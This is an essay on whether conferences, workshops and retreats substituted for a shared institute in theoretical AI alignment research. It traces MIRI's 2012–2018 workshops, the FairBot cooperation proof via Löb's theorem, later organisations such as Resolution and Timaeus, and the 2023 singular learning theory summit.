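# Conferences and workshops in theoretical AI alignment: did they do the work of a shared institute?

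## Who the scattered researchers are and what a shared institute would do for them

Theoretical AI alignment is mathematical and conceptual research on how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It mostly produces definitions, theorems and arguments, and involves fewer experiments on existing models than other AI safety work. One part of it, agent foundations, asks what an agent is, what it means for one to have a goal and what makes a choice rational. It draws on decision theory, logic, probability and related fields. For about a decade, much of this work was done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI parted with its agent foundations researchers in 2024, and since then many people in the field have worked alone or in small organisations and met at conferences, workshops and retreats. Funders can pay for such meetings or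 for a permanent institute, so whether the meetings can do an institute's work is a practical question.

### An agent inside its own world

The textbook theory of rational choice treats an agent as separate from its environment, with observations coming in and actions going out. The agent assigns a probability to each way the environment might be, revises these probabilities as observations arrive, and takes the action with the best expected result. This picture fits a Go program well enough because the board is small, the rules never change, and the program is not part of the board.

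The standard results about learning from evidence assume that the learner's list of possible worlds includes the true one. An AI system that acts in the real world fits this assumption badly, because it is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose such a system runs in a data centre and must decide whether to install a new version of itself. The true world contains the data centre, the system and the system's list of possible worlds. A complete and correct entry on that list would have to contain a copy of the whole list and everything else in the world, and in general the list has no room for such an entry.

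The system also has to choose between options, which it does by working out what would happen if it took each one. But if it can read its own code, it may be able to prove that it will not take a particular option. In ordinary logic anything follows from a supposition already proved false, so it could then prove anything about what taking that option would lead to. The system cannot predict in detail what a cleverer new version of itself would do either, so it has to trust the new version on general grounds, such as its goals.

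In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called this family of problems "embedded agency". The term refers to reasoning systems that have no crisp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves and may contain parts that work against each other. Researchers have built partial tools for these problems, and MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) singled out two. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models reasoning when the true environment may not be among those the reasoner considers. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and world as derived rather than assumed.

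Soares called the aim of MIRI's research "deconfusion", roughly the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI's researchers did not expect solutions to read like building instructions. Others have since widened the field. Participants in a 2023 dialogue, *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, used "agent foundations" to mean conceptual and formal work on agency in general, including MIRI's work on decision theory and logic. The topics listed for *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, included game theory, models of the world at several levels of detail, and the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts.

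### From one institute to many addresses

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky came to think this was a mistake, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, agent foundations became its main focus only in 2013. In 2017 the leadership moved most of the institute's effort to new, engineering-heavy research, in which staff wrote software to test their intuitions. Work on agent foundations continued alongside this research.

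In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, out of concern that insights into alignment might also help people build more capable AI. He conceded that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outsiders on the new directions and called this "a real cost". So for several years the largest concentration of these researchers was partly closed to the rest of the field. An institute like that can help its own researchers a great deal without doing much for those elsewhere.

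In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed", but he did not include agent foundations in that judgment. In the same post, MIRI counted Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year.

The team scattered because MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and public communication would probably come ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributed the change to growing pessimism about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hope for international agreements to halt frontier AI. On 14 June MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's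 fiscal sponsorship with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, newly independent, reported having been without a job for more than a month, with no grant yet and a Patreon page for small donations. The decision process at MIRI, and then applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of Demski's research time that year. Demski was also tired of secrecy, and wrote that research behind closed doors lacks the feedback that public work gets and probably goes more slowly as a result, "contrary to some views at MIRI".

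Alignment researchers had never all worked at MIRI. Iliad (2025), an organisation that grew out of the ILIAD conferences begun in 2024, traced much early alignment work to MIRI and to two internet forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Far more safety research now takes place at machine learning conferences and in company laboratories, but most of it is empirical, and in Iliad's view academic journals are still a poor fit for abstract and long-term work. In 2026 Iliad was running fellowships and short training courses as well as conferences. *Abram Demski*, a mentor page from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, lists Demski's affiliation as AFFINE, a small organisation that runs alignment seminars.

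Part of the old team later came back together at Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It brought together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small organisation that applies a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to alignment. Its founders said no large organisation focused on theory existed, though they mentioned ARC and Simplex as smaller ones that were growing. They aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large presence in Berkeley and others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Jeremy Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, later named Kaarel Hänni as a colleague there, along with Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, who had all worked at MIRI. Resolution reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108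 million of the grant was assured and the other $52 million depended on hiring and computing needs.

The agent foundations group went about two years without a common employer. During that time it most needed meetings to do the work of an institute, and two years is a short time to judge mathematical research.

### What an institute supplies

A shared institute employs researchers on related problems in one place all year. Resolution's founders have made the fullest recent case for one in this field. They argue that science moves fastest when talented people with the right taste and context work in the same building and talk regularly. They think superintelligence may arrive in about three years, and separate organisations that share ideas every six months would manage only six exchanges by then. The founders were recruiting and raising money at the time, and their main evidence was their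 own experience of working together across two organisations. Still, their argument gives a fair idea of what meetings would have to provide in place of an institute.

An institute gives researchers problems to work on. When someone gets stuck, a colleague with different tools may be able to supply the missing step or may want to take up the question. Resolution's founders give the example of research on heuristic arguments, which tries to estimate what a model will do without a full proof. This research keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, that specialists in that field might be able to settle. A meeting has done this well when people who did not pose a problem later work on it, preferably including some who did not attend. Listing open questions at the end of a workshop report is not enough.

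A shared institute also builds collaborations, partly by making it easy for researchers to try working together and find out who works well with whom. Soares listed the loss of such trials among the drawbacks of MIRI's secrecy. A joint paper or a new organisation would be evidence that a meeting did the same. That evidence is stronger if the people involved had not worked together before and if their partnership lasted beyond the week of the meeting.

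The last function, transmitting tacit standards, is the hardest to observe. Tacit standards are judgements about which problems are worth attacking and what counts as progress, and people learn them more by working with others than from texts. A well-known example from mathematics is the reaction to the proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing all possible maps to nearly two thousand configurations, which a computer then checked. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, as a commenter on the 2023 dialogue recalled. It was logically valid, but it didn't let the reader see why the theorem is true, which they expected a proof to do. Textbooks don't list this among the requirements for a proof, so students learn to expect it by seeing which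 arguments their supervisors like.

Alignment theory depends heavily on such judgements because it has few experiments or products to show which work is good. Resolution's founders say that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that people learn to choose well through long experience and intensive mentorship. For years, MIRI hired only people who closely matched its "research taste". Soares also reported meeting people who had read MIRI's papers, tried to infer why anyone had written them, and deeply misunderstood. If that report is accurate, the papers conveyed the theorems but not the reasons for caring about them.

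If a meeting has taught people a standard, they should judge work differently afterwards. A researcher might drop a favourite problem, or reviewers might start requiring something they used to let authors omit. There is plenty of room for such change. Iliad described academics who find alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, and alignment researchers who find academic work slow, incremental and too attached to credentials. It saw substantial truth in many complaints on both sides.

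Gathering everyone in one place also has drawbacks. Soares observed in 2018 that solitary or isolated people have often done early-stage science, perhaps because they need not keep translating a new idea into the language others already use. Another commenter on the 2023 dialogue worried that too much emphasis on particular alignment problems would make people's thinking too alike while the basic concepts were still missing. Resolution's founders partly address these concerns by planning to give their research directors substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring, to keep what makes small teams succeed. They do not plan to take on people early enough in their careers to need substantial mentorship, and they admit that this may hurt that group. Gillen's team hopes to hire interns and junior researchers later, but until it does, the people with the most to learn about tacit standards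 will have to learn them elsewhere.

### Four kinds of meeting

By 2020, MIRI's staff had noticed that small retreats produced an unusual number of good conversations. They attributed much of this to novelty and the fixed end date, but suspected there was another cause and hoped to build a workplace that had some of that every day. So an institute has also compared itself with meetings, and it took the meetings as its model.

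These meetings vary widely in size and format, however. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* advertised a small conference with room for about 35 people. For August 2026, Iliad planned ILIAD, an unconference for 150 to 200 people, where participants propose and lead most of the sessions. MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of the institute's own events, shows groups of eight to twenty people gathered around a set topic. AFFINE describes its first seminar as an intensive retreat driven by peer tutoring. Participants lived on site, scheduled sessions for one another and argued at whiteboards between meals and volleyball.

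| Type | Size | Who gets in | Length | Who sets the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | About 35 at Carnegie Mellon in 2026; often far larger in other fields | Applicants whom the organisers accept | Five days | The organisers |
| Unconference | 150 to 200 planned for ILIAD 2026 | Applicants whom the organisers accept | Five days | Mostly the participants |
| Invited workshop | 8 to 20 at MIRI | People whom the organisers choose for a set question | Usually two to nine days; three weeks in one case | The organisers choose the question, and the group works on it |
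| Retreat | Small enough for everyone to live together | Varies: one organisation's staff, or outsiders it admits | A few days to several weeks | A loose frame, with much of the day left to participants |

The labels overlap. Iliad calls its August event both a conference and an unconference, and AFFINE calls its retreat a seminar. But the format still affects what attendees can expect. Ten people who spend a week on one question have a fair chance of leaving with a draft. At an unconference for 150, each person can meet many more strangers but has much less time with each. People probably pick up tacit standards most easily by watching each other work for days, which favours retreats and longer workshops, though the alignment gatherings offer little evidence either way.

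### Work that would have happened anyway

The selection effect is the error of crediting a meeting with work its participants would have done anyway. Suppose a workshop's organisers admit the stronger ten of twenty applicants, who would have written five papers over the next year without the workshop. After attending, they write six, while the ten who stayed at home write two. The workshop added one paper, but comparing the two groups would credit it with four, because the other three come from the choice of participants. In a real case, nobody can observe how many papers the participants would have written without the workshop.

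Organisers in this field are selective about participants, as they should be if they want a good meeting. Iliad (2026) told applicants to its fellowship and training courses that it would choose them by estimated mathematical strength. All nine people at MIRI's May 2014 workshop were, in MIRI's words, "veterans of past workshops". A joint report from that group is evidence that its members could work together, but they knew that before the workshop.

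The usual remedy is a comparison group. Organisers with more good applicants than places could draw lots among the borderline cases, then follow both those admitted and those turned away for a few years. Researchers have run experiments of roughly this kind on scientific meetings in other fields. None of the well-documented alignment gatherings between 2012 and 2026 is known to have had a comparison group, so the evidence has to come from dated records of problems first posed at a gathering, co-authors with no earlier connection, and participants' accounts of what they would otherwise have been doing. Each of these is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, and participants who enjoyed a gathering are not neutral about its effects.

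Secrecy can instead make meetings look less successful than they were. From 2018 MIRI kept most of its new results private, so a meeting of its researchers could have gone very well and left no public trace. A thin public record from those years is therefore poor evidence that the meetings failed.

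## MIRI's research workshops, 2012–2018

Between November 2012 and July 2018, MIRI held at least 26 research workshops, nearly all of them in Berkeley. They are a good baseline for judging later meetings because an institute backed them. MIRI chose the problems, paid people to organise the events, and could hire participants who did well.

The series began as an experiment. Before 2013 MIRI had put more effort into public outreach than into research. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, explained that a week-long meeting of four people had gone well enough to suggest a strategy built on workshops. MIRI wanted to use them to find people it could hire, introduce more researchers to its problems, and make progress on those problems.

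| When | Size and length | Who came | Question | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 people, one week | MIRI's founder and three outsiders | How a system can reason about its own beliefs | Draft paper on probabilistic logic |
| April 2013 | 12 people coming and going over three weeks | The first four and eight others | As many open problems as possible | Papers on cooperation between programs and on self-modifying systems |
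| July to December 2013, four workshops | 8 to 13 people, one week each | Invited researchers and selected applicants | Self-reference and probability; decision theory in September | One report from July, seven from December |
| May 2014 | 9 people, nine days | Only veterans of earlier workshops | Decision theory and self-modifying systems | At least one technical report |
| May to August 2015, six workshops | 9 to 11 people, three days each | Four MIRI researchers, with mostly new guests | One topic each from MIRI's agenda | Online posts about projects begun there |
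| May and June 2016, four colloquium workshops | 14 to 20 people, one or two days each | Researchers from universities and companies | Transparency, robustness, preferences, multi-agent problems | None listed |
| Rest of 2016, five workshops | 8 to 13 people, three days each | Staff, veterans and machine learning researchers | Self-reference, machine learning, agent foundations | None listed |
| March 2017 to July 2018, four workshops | 10 to 13 people where the lists are reliable, two or three days each | Newcomers, outside alignment researchers, interns | Agent foundations and its relation to other approaches | None listed |

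MIRI's archive of these events contains mistakes that would mislead anyone tracing who worked with whom. It starts in April 2013, and its entry for that month has the title and eight names of the July workshop. Those names can't be right, because they leave out Paul Christiano, Patrick LaVictoire and Mihály Bárász, three of the six people who wrote a paper that the same entry credits to the workshop. Before the meeting MIRI had announced twelve names, the four people from November and eight more. Adding those twelve to the archive's lists for the rest of 2013 gives 35 different people, which matches Muehlhauser's figure for the year. Using the archive's April list instead gives 33.

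The archive also lists one April 2016 workshop twice and gives the same ten names for the April and November 2017 workshops. The names fit November's topic (the overlap between MIRI's research and Christiano's) much better than April's (machine learning), so the missing attendance list is probably April's.

### The first two workshops

The four people who met in November 2012 were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano (then at UC Berkeley), and two Google engineers, Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff. They worked on an old problem with self-reference. If a language can express that its own sentences are true, it can also express "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that this prevents any consistent and reasonably expressive formal language from defining its own notion of truth. This creates a difficulty for an AI system that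 has to reason about whether its own beliefs are right.

Christiano avoided the problem by using probabilities in place of true and false. The system assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, which it can determine to any precision short of exactness. Suppose it assigns 0.3 to the sentence "this sentence has a probability below one half". The sentence would then be true, and the system could verify this, so it should have assigned 1. If it assigned 0.7, it could verify that the sentence was false, so it should have assigned 0. Exactly one half avoids the contradiction, because the system cannot distinguish one half from a number very slightly below it. MIRI thought this might be the first definition of truth expressive enough for this kind of reasoning, and a draft paper followed.

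At its April 2013 workshop, MIRI worked on many problems at once to find out quickly which ones it could make progress on and which researchers might contribute. Only five of the twelve participants could stay for the full three weeks. They made the most progress on Christiano's probabilistic logic, an obstacle to self-modifying systems, and cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. The history of the cooperation work is unusually well documented because MIRI later asked many of the contributors who had supplied which piece.

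### Why two FairBots cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives a player one point more whatever the other player does. If both defect for this reason, they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2.

The game changes if the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before moving. Game theorists have known since the 1980s of a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and no opponent can take advantage of them, but rewriting one copy in another programming language makes both defect. FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise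 defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can both be coded as numbers, so arithmetic can express statements about what a program does and what can be proved.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each is looking for a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 decides between them. Write □S for the arithmetical statement "there is a proof of S". Löb's theorem is then:

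> If Peano Arithmetic proves □S → S, it also proves S.

The axioms of arithmetic can prove the condition "if S has a proof, then S is true" (□S → S) only for statements S that they can prove anyway. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose arithmetic proves the condition for some S. If we add "not S" as a new axiom, the enlarged system proves that S has no proof from the original axioms. It thereby proves its own consistency, since any contradiction derived from "not S" would be a proof of S. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. So "not S" leads to a contradiction, and the original axioms prove S.

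*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applied the theorem to two separately written FairBots. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B. Arithmetic can prove both of these from the programs' code.
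2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of S. Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

A matching argument for defection does not work. To prove that a FairBot defects, arithmetic would have to prove that some statement has no proof. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, arithmetic would then be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. FairBot is also safe from exploitation as long as arithmetic proves only true statements, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other side will too.

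Nobody could run this version of FairBot, since its search never ends if no proof exists. A FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs behaves the same way once the limit is high enough. Andrew Critch later worked out a version of Löb's theorem for this case. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still considered it an open problem in September 2026 how high the limit must be, and also wanted someone to establish a condition that Critch's theorem needs.

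### What the April workshop added

FairBot and the proof that it cooperates with itself predated the workshop. Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posted the idea on LessWrong in 2010. In the post, *AI cooperation in practice*, he warned that "the proof is probably wrong or incomplete". Some of the credit may belong to a workshop on decision theory that MIRI held in March 2010, which led to a mailing list. Vladimir Nesov, one of the researchers involved, recalled in MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) that Slepnev turned to the Prisoner's Dilemma after discussion on that list. Muehlhauser credited the list with much of the later progress in this kind of decision theory, mostly by people MIRI did not employ.

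In April 2012 LaVictoire, a mathematics postdoc in Madison, posted an attempt to formalise one of Yudkowsky's ideas about decisions, but other researchers hardly reacted. LaVictoire sought out Yudkowsky, Christiano and several others on a trip to the San Francisco area that July, and their interest encouraged LaVictoire to continue. In August Slepnev, who was also visiting, pointed out a fatal flaw. LaVictoire repaired it in September and started a draft about the resulting program, Masquerade. Slepnev then insisted that the work needed results showing that the program was, in some sense, the best possible. LaVictoire defined "best" and in October found that Masquerade did not meet the definition.

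This is one of the clearest cases in the field's history of one researcher passing a standard to another, and it happened in private conversations months before the April workshop.

That was roughly the state of the project when the workshop opened. LaVictoire gave the others a tutorial on Masquerade, and by adjusting it they arrived at the idea of a modal agent, a program whose choice depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. Bárász and Herreshoff wrote software that computes how any two modal agents will behave towards each other. Near the end of the workshop, Christiano found PrudentBot, which corrects a weakness in FairBot.

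FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, although it would score higher by defecting. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An indiscriminate cooperator fails this check, while FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass it. PrudentBot has to assume that arithmetic is consistent for this second proof, since arithmetic alone can never prove that a FairBot defects. Barasz and colleagues also showed that a modal agent cannot get the same results by looking only at how its opponent treats it.

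In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post announcing the paper, LaVictoire (2013) recalled that the group found nothing better than Masquerade until it had the software. LaVictoire already had a draft and would probably have published something without the workshop. But PrudentBot is harder to attribute to the selection effect, because the search for a better program had made little progress since October, and the workshop brought LaVictoire together with two people who could write the tool that got it progressing again. MIRI's history mentions no earlier joint work between LaVictoire and either of them.

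Participants at later workshops did some of the checking that a referee would do. In September 2013 Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher, found that one of the paper's claims was much harder to prove than LaVictoire had thought. Herreshoff's repair grew so long that LaVictoire cut the proof. In December Benja Fallenstein, a co-author, found a gap in the argument that only a modal agent's logical description matters, and supplied patches. The final version appeared in January 2014, and MIRI later reported that a workshop at AAAI-14, an AI conference, had accepted a shortened version.

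Others took the subject further. Levine describes work by Duclaux and colleagues, who wrote the cooperation proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have studied a rival approach in which programs simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. Duclaux, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer do not appear in MIRI's attendance lists, though the lists leave out everyone at the 2016 colloquium. The Lean work is better evidence that MIRI gave others a problem to work on, because it takes up the Löbian argument itself. The simulation research might well exist without MIRI, since economists and computer scientists were studying programs that read each other's code long before MIRI's first workshop.

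### Getting results written down

The other four workshops of 2013 each lasted a week and addressed narrower questions. In July, eight people studied an obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for self-modifying systems. Ideally, a system about to hand over to a successor could infer that whatever the successor proves is true. But if it could prove this for every statement, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky had brought a draft on the problem to the April workshop, revised it heavily because of progress made there, and published it in June.

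July's main result was about a different question, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a sensible system should grow more confident in a claim like this as it checks more numbers. The workshop's participants showed that a system which becomes certain of all true claims of this form can end up giving probability zero to true claims of a more complicated form, "for every number there is another number such that...". The conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes has that form. Will Sawin of Princeton and Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, wrote up the result that month. MIRI (2014) released their report 17 months later, on 16 December 2014, though Demski had already described the result in a blog post. MIRI's archive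 still lists the results of September's workshop on decision theory as "being written up".

The organisers changed the format for the December workshop. Fallenstein (2013), in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, explained that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so this time the participants set aside hours during the week, and in the days just after it, to write up what they had in "quick and somewhat dirty form". The post went out the following week with seven short reports.

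One theme of the week was a flaw in Demski's earlier method for assigning probabilities. If the evidence shows that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10<sup>100</sup> have some property, one would expect a particular number in that range to have it with probability about 0.9, but Demski's method did not give this result. Other reports dealt with agents that reason about their successors.

MIRI lists a single author for each of the seven reports, and Fallenstein wrote three of them. The reports are good evidence that setting aside time to write gets results out sooner, but weak evidence of new collaborations. Several also built on the July and November workshops and on work by Christiano, Fallenstein and others in between, so the mathematics can't all be credited to the week in December.

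The nine veterans MIRI brought together in May 2014 included all six people who wrote the cooperation paper. The group had lasted more than a year, although MIRI chose and invited its members.

### What MIRI supplied between meetings

At the end of 2013, its busiest year of long workshops, MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. It was much closer to an events office with a research programme than to the building full of colleagues that Resolution's founders have in mind. The 2013 results are therefore better evidence for the value of meetings than the phrase "an institute stood behind them" might suggest.

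However, the office also did a good deal. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October 2013, Yudkowsky said that three colleagues ran the administration and organised the workshops. Muehlhauser thought it right to have more operations staff than researchers, because good organisers were easier to find and could relieve the researchers of grant proposals, events and bibliographies. Christiano, whom MIRI counted as a research associate, was still developing the probabilistic logic that had come out of a week-long workshop eleven months earlier, in November 2012. He had given a talk about it at Harvard and was preparing a journal article.

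MIRI also wrote problems down so that people who had not attended the workshops could work on them. The paper on self-modifying systems took about two months of researchers' time, so MIRI tried a quicker method. Yudkowsky shared a rough account of the next problem in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned it into readable posts. Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials, and newcomers could use a public reading list to see which mathematics to learn first.

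MIRI also used the workshops to find and assess potential hires. Between June and December 2013 it received 227 serious applications to attend and judged 60 of the applicants promising, 23 of whom attended a workshop that year. MIRI had little or no earlier contact with about half of those 23. In March 2014 MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Fallenstein, who had attended four workshops, and Nate Soares, who had attended one. It advised readers who wanted to join the team to apply for a workshop.

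Nate Soares is the best example of a workshop changing what someone did. In *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* (2015), Soares recalled working at Google at the time of the December 2013 workshop and getting a job offer soon afterwards. A dozen papers followed in little more than a year, six of them for MIRI's technical agenda. Soares had already worked through much of the reading list before the workshop, and someone that determined might have reached MIRI anyway. But the week let Soares and MIRI find out whether the work was a good fit, and the papers would have been much harder to write without the salary that followed.

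By early 2015 MIRI had four full-time technical researchers, according to its *2014 review* (2015), and about 85 people had attended its small local MIRIx workshops. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) dates the technical agenda's publication to the start of 2015. From then on, workshop topics could come from a written programme.

MIRI was less successful at getting people to work on its problems on their own. First-time participants in 2013 gave a median score of 8.5 out of 10 for how happy they were to have come, but Muehlhauser had hoped that they would produce more independent research afterwards. He thought that people made more progress when they saw the work as research on AI safety than when they merely found the mathematics interesting. Strong researchers often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that following it took more effort than they cared to spend. Nearly all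 the participants were under 30, and only three of the 35 held a faculty post. The workshops were therefore better suited to teaching young people MIRI's judgement than to showing MIRI how an established field judges a paper.

Some attendees were unpersuaded. Jacob Steinhardt, who was listed for the April 2013 workshop, doubted in the strategy conversation that October that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Steinhardt also disputed that researchers generally saw self-reflection as an important problem in AI.

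### Forty guests in 2015

The six introductory workshops of 2015 lasted three days each. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire attended all six. MIRI had hired Fallenstein and Soares as researchers since 2013, and LaVictoire had also joined the staff by then. Three workshops dealt with decision theory, two with logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to unproved statements) and one with how a system can trust a successor smarter than itself. Only five of the forty guests had been to a workshop in 2013, and no guest attended more than one workshop that summer.

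MIRI's later lists show three of the forty on its staff: Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Demski. Garrabrant, then at UCLA, and Eisenstat, then at Twitter, came to the first workshop in May. Near the end of the year, MIRI announced in a newsletter carried by the Future of Life Institute that Garrabrant was joining its full-time research team. Eisenstat had found MIRI's work before the invitation. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a local meeting that February where four people discussed papers by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski. Demski had attended workshops since July 2013, was still at the University of Southern California in November 2016, and was at MIRI a year later.

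So a good part of Resolution's agent foundations team attended these workshops before they shared an employer. Three hires out of forty guests is a respectable result for eighteen days of meetings, if MIRI found them through the workshops. But Eisenstat and Demski were already working on MIRI's problems, so the workshops probably helped MIRI more to judge them than to discover them.

Vanessa Kosoy and Jacob Hilton attended the first workshop on logical uncertainty, at the end of May 2015. Hilton had also attended the November 2013 workshop in Oxford, the first that MIRI held outside Berkeley. MIRI's lists show neither of them as staff, but both were at ILIAD about a decade later, as was Garrabrant. Alex Appel, who later worked with Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, attended MIRI workshops in March 2017 and July 2018. No list has Kosoy and Appel at the same workshop, so there is no sign that they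 met through one.

Logical uncertainty was also a topic at three of the 2013 workshops. In 2016 Garrabrant and four co-authors published an answer, logical induction. As Levine explains it, a logical inductor prices each mathematical statement like a share that pays out if the statement is true, and revises the prices every day as more proofs come in. The prices count as reasonable if no trader who computes efficiently and limits its possible losses can make unlimited profits from them. MIRI kept work on the question going for three years, which a week's meeting could not have done. Over that time there were five workshops with changing participants, and by 2016 MIRI employed the person who did most to answer the question.

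An institute can also drop a question. According to *Prediction based robust cooperation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, MIRI's agent foundations research moved from proofs to probabilistic prediction over about a year. The new framework avoided much of the trouble that Löb's theorem had caused for self-trust, but the argument that lets two FairBots cooperate no longer worked. The post sketched a replacement and invited others to improve it.

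### Meetings with outsiders, 2016–2018

From 2016, MIRI used its workshops more for meeting researchers with other approaches. The Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI included four short workshops in May and June, with people from Oxford, Berkeley, Google Research, IBM and many other institutions. The archive lists the institutions but not the participants, so it is impossible to trace any collaborations that began there. Three workshops on machine learning and AI safety followed between August and December, each with eight to eleven people. A separate meeting in November 2016 returned to agent foundations, with thirteen people, most of them veterans.

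In March 2017, eleven people attended a weekend workshop for researchers with technical backgrounds, most of whom had not worked much with MIRI before. That November, ten people, including Christiano and the decision theorist Wei Dai, compared MIRI's programme with the work Christiano was then doing at OpenAI. In July 2018, thirteen people, mostly research interns from MIRI and from UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, spent a weekend on open problems.

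The archive lists topics for all the workshops after 2015 but no papers or reports. The format is a more likely reason than MIRI's later secrecy, which does not explain the gap, at least for 2016. Most of these meetings lasted two or three days and brought together people with different assumptions, who would have needed much of that time to understand one another. The 2013 workshops that produced papers lasted at least a week. Some later meetings may have changed what people worked on, but no public record shows it.

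MIRI still got people to write when it set time aside. In July 2018, it gave everyone at its summer fellows programme a day to write up ideas they had been thinking about, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collected 28 posts from that day. The writers included Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was later involved in ILIAD.

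## The 2023 singular learning theory summit and the founding of Timaeus

Five years after MIRI's writing day, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was helping to bring a different kind of mathematics, singular learning theory, into alignment. It uses geometry to study how statistical models learn from data. A two-week summit in Berkeley introduced the theory to alignment researchers in June 2023, and by the end of October a few of the people behind the summit had founded Timaeus to work on it.

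The summit opened on 19 June with a week of tutorials, streamed live from the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. In-person research talks followed at a nearby venue until 1 July. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) invited anyone interested to register for free. The announced speakers included Shaowei Lin, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei of the University of Melbourne, Gietelink Oldenziel, and Jesse Hoogland, who became Timaeus's executive director. Sumio Watanabe, the Japanese mathematician who founded the theory, gave the keynote. Timaeus later listed the summit as the first of its conferences, although the organisation did not yet exist in June.

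The organisers wanted to teach alignment researchers the theory, start new collaborations and develop tools. They designed the tutorials for people with a technical undergraduate degree and planned to spend the second week applying the theory to one small neural network.

### Two models with two parameters

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which any change to the parameters changes the predictions. An example is the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which predicts a number from two inputs. Neural networks are not regular. The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, so it predicts w₁w₂x. Doubling one weight and halving the other doesn't change the prediction.

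Suppose the right answer is always zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the regular model's average squared error, or loss, is w₁² + w₂², which is zero only when both weights are zero. The network's loss is w₁²w₂², which is zero when either weight is, so its zero-loss settings form a cross along the two axes. From the centre, you can change either weight without adding error, but not both at once.

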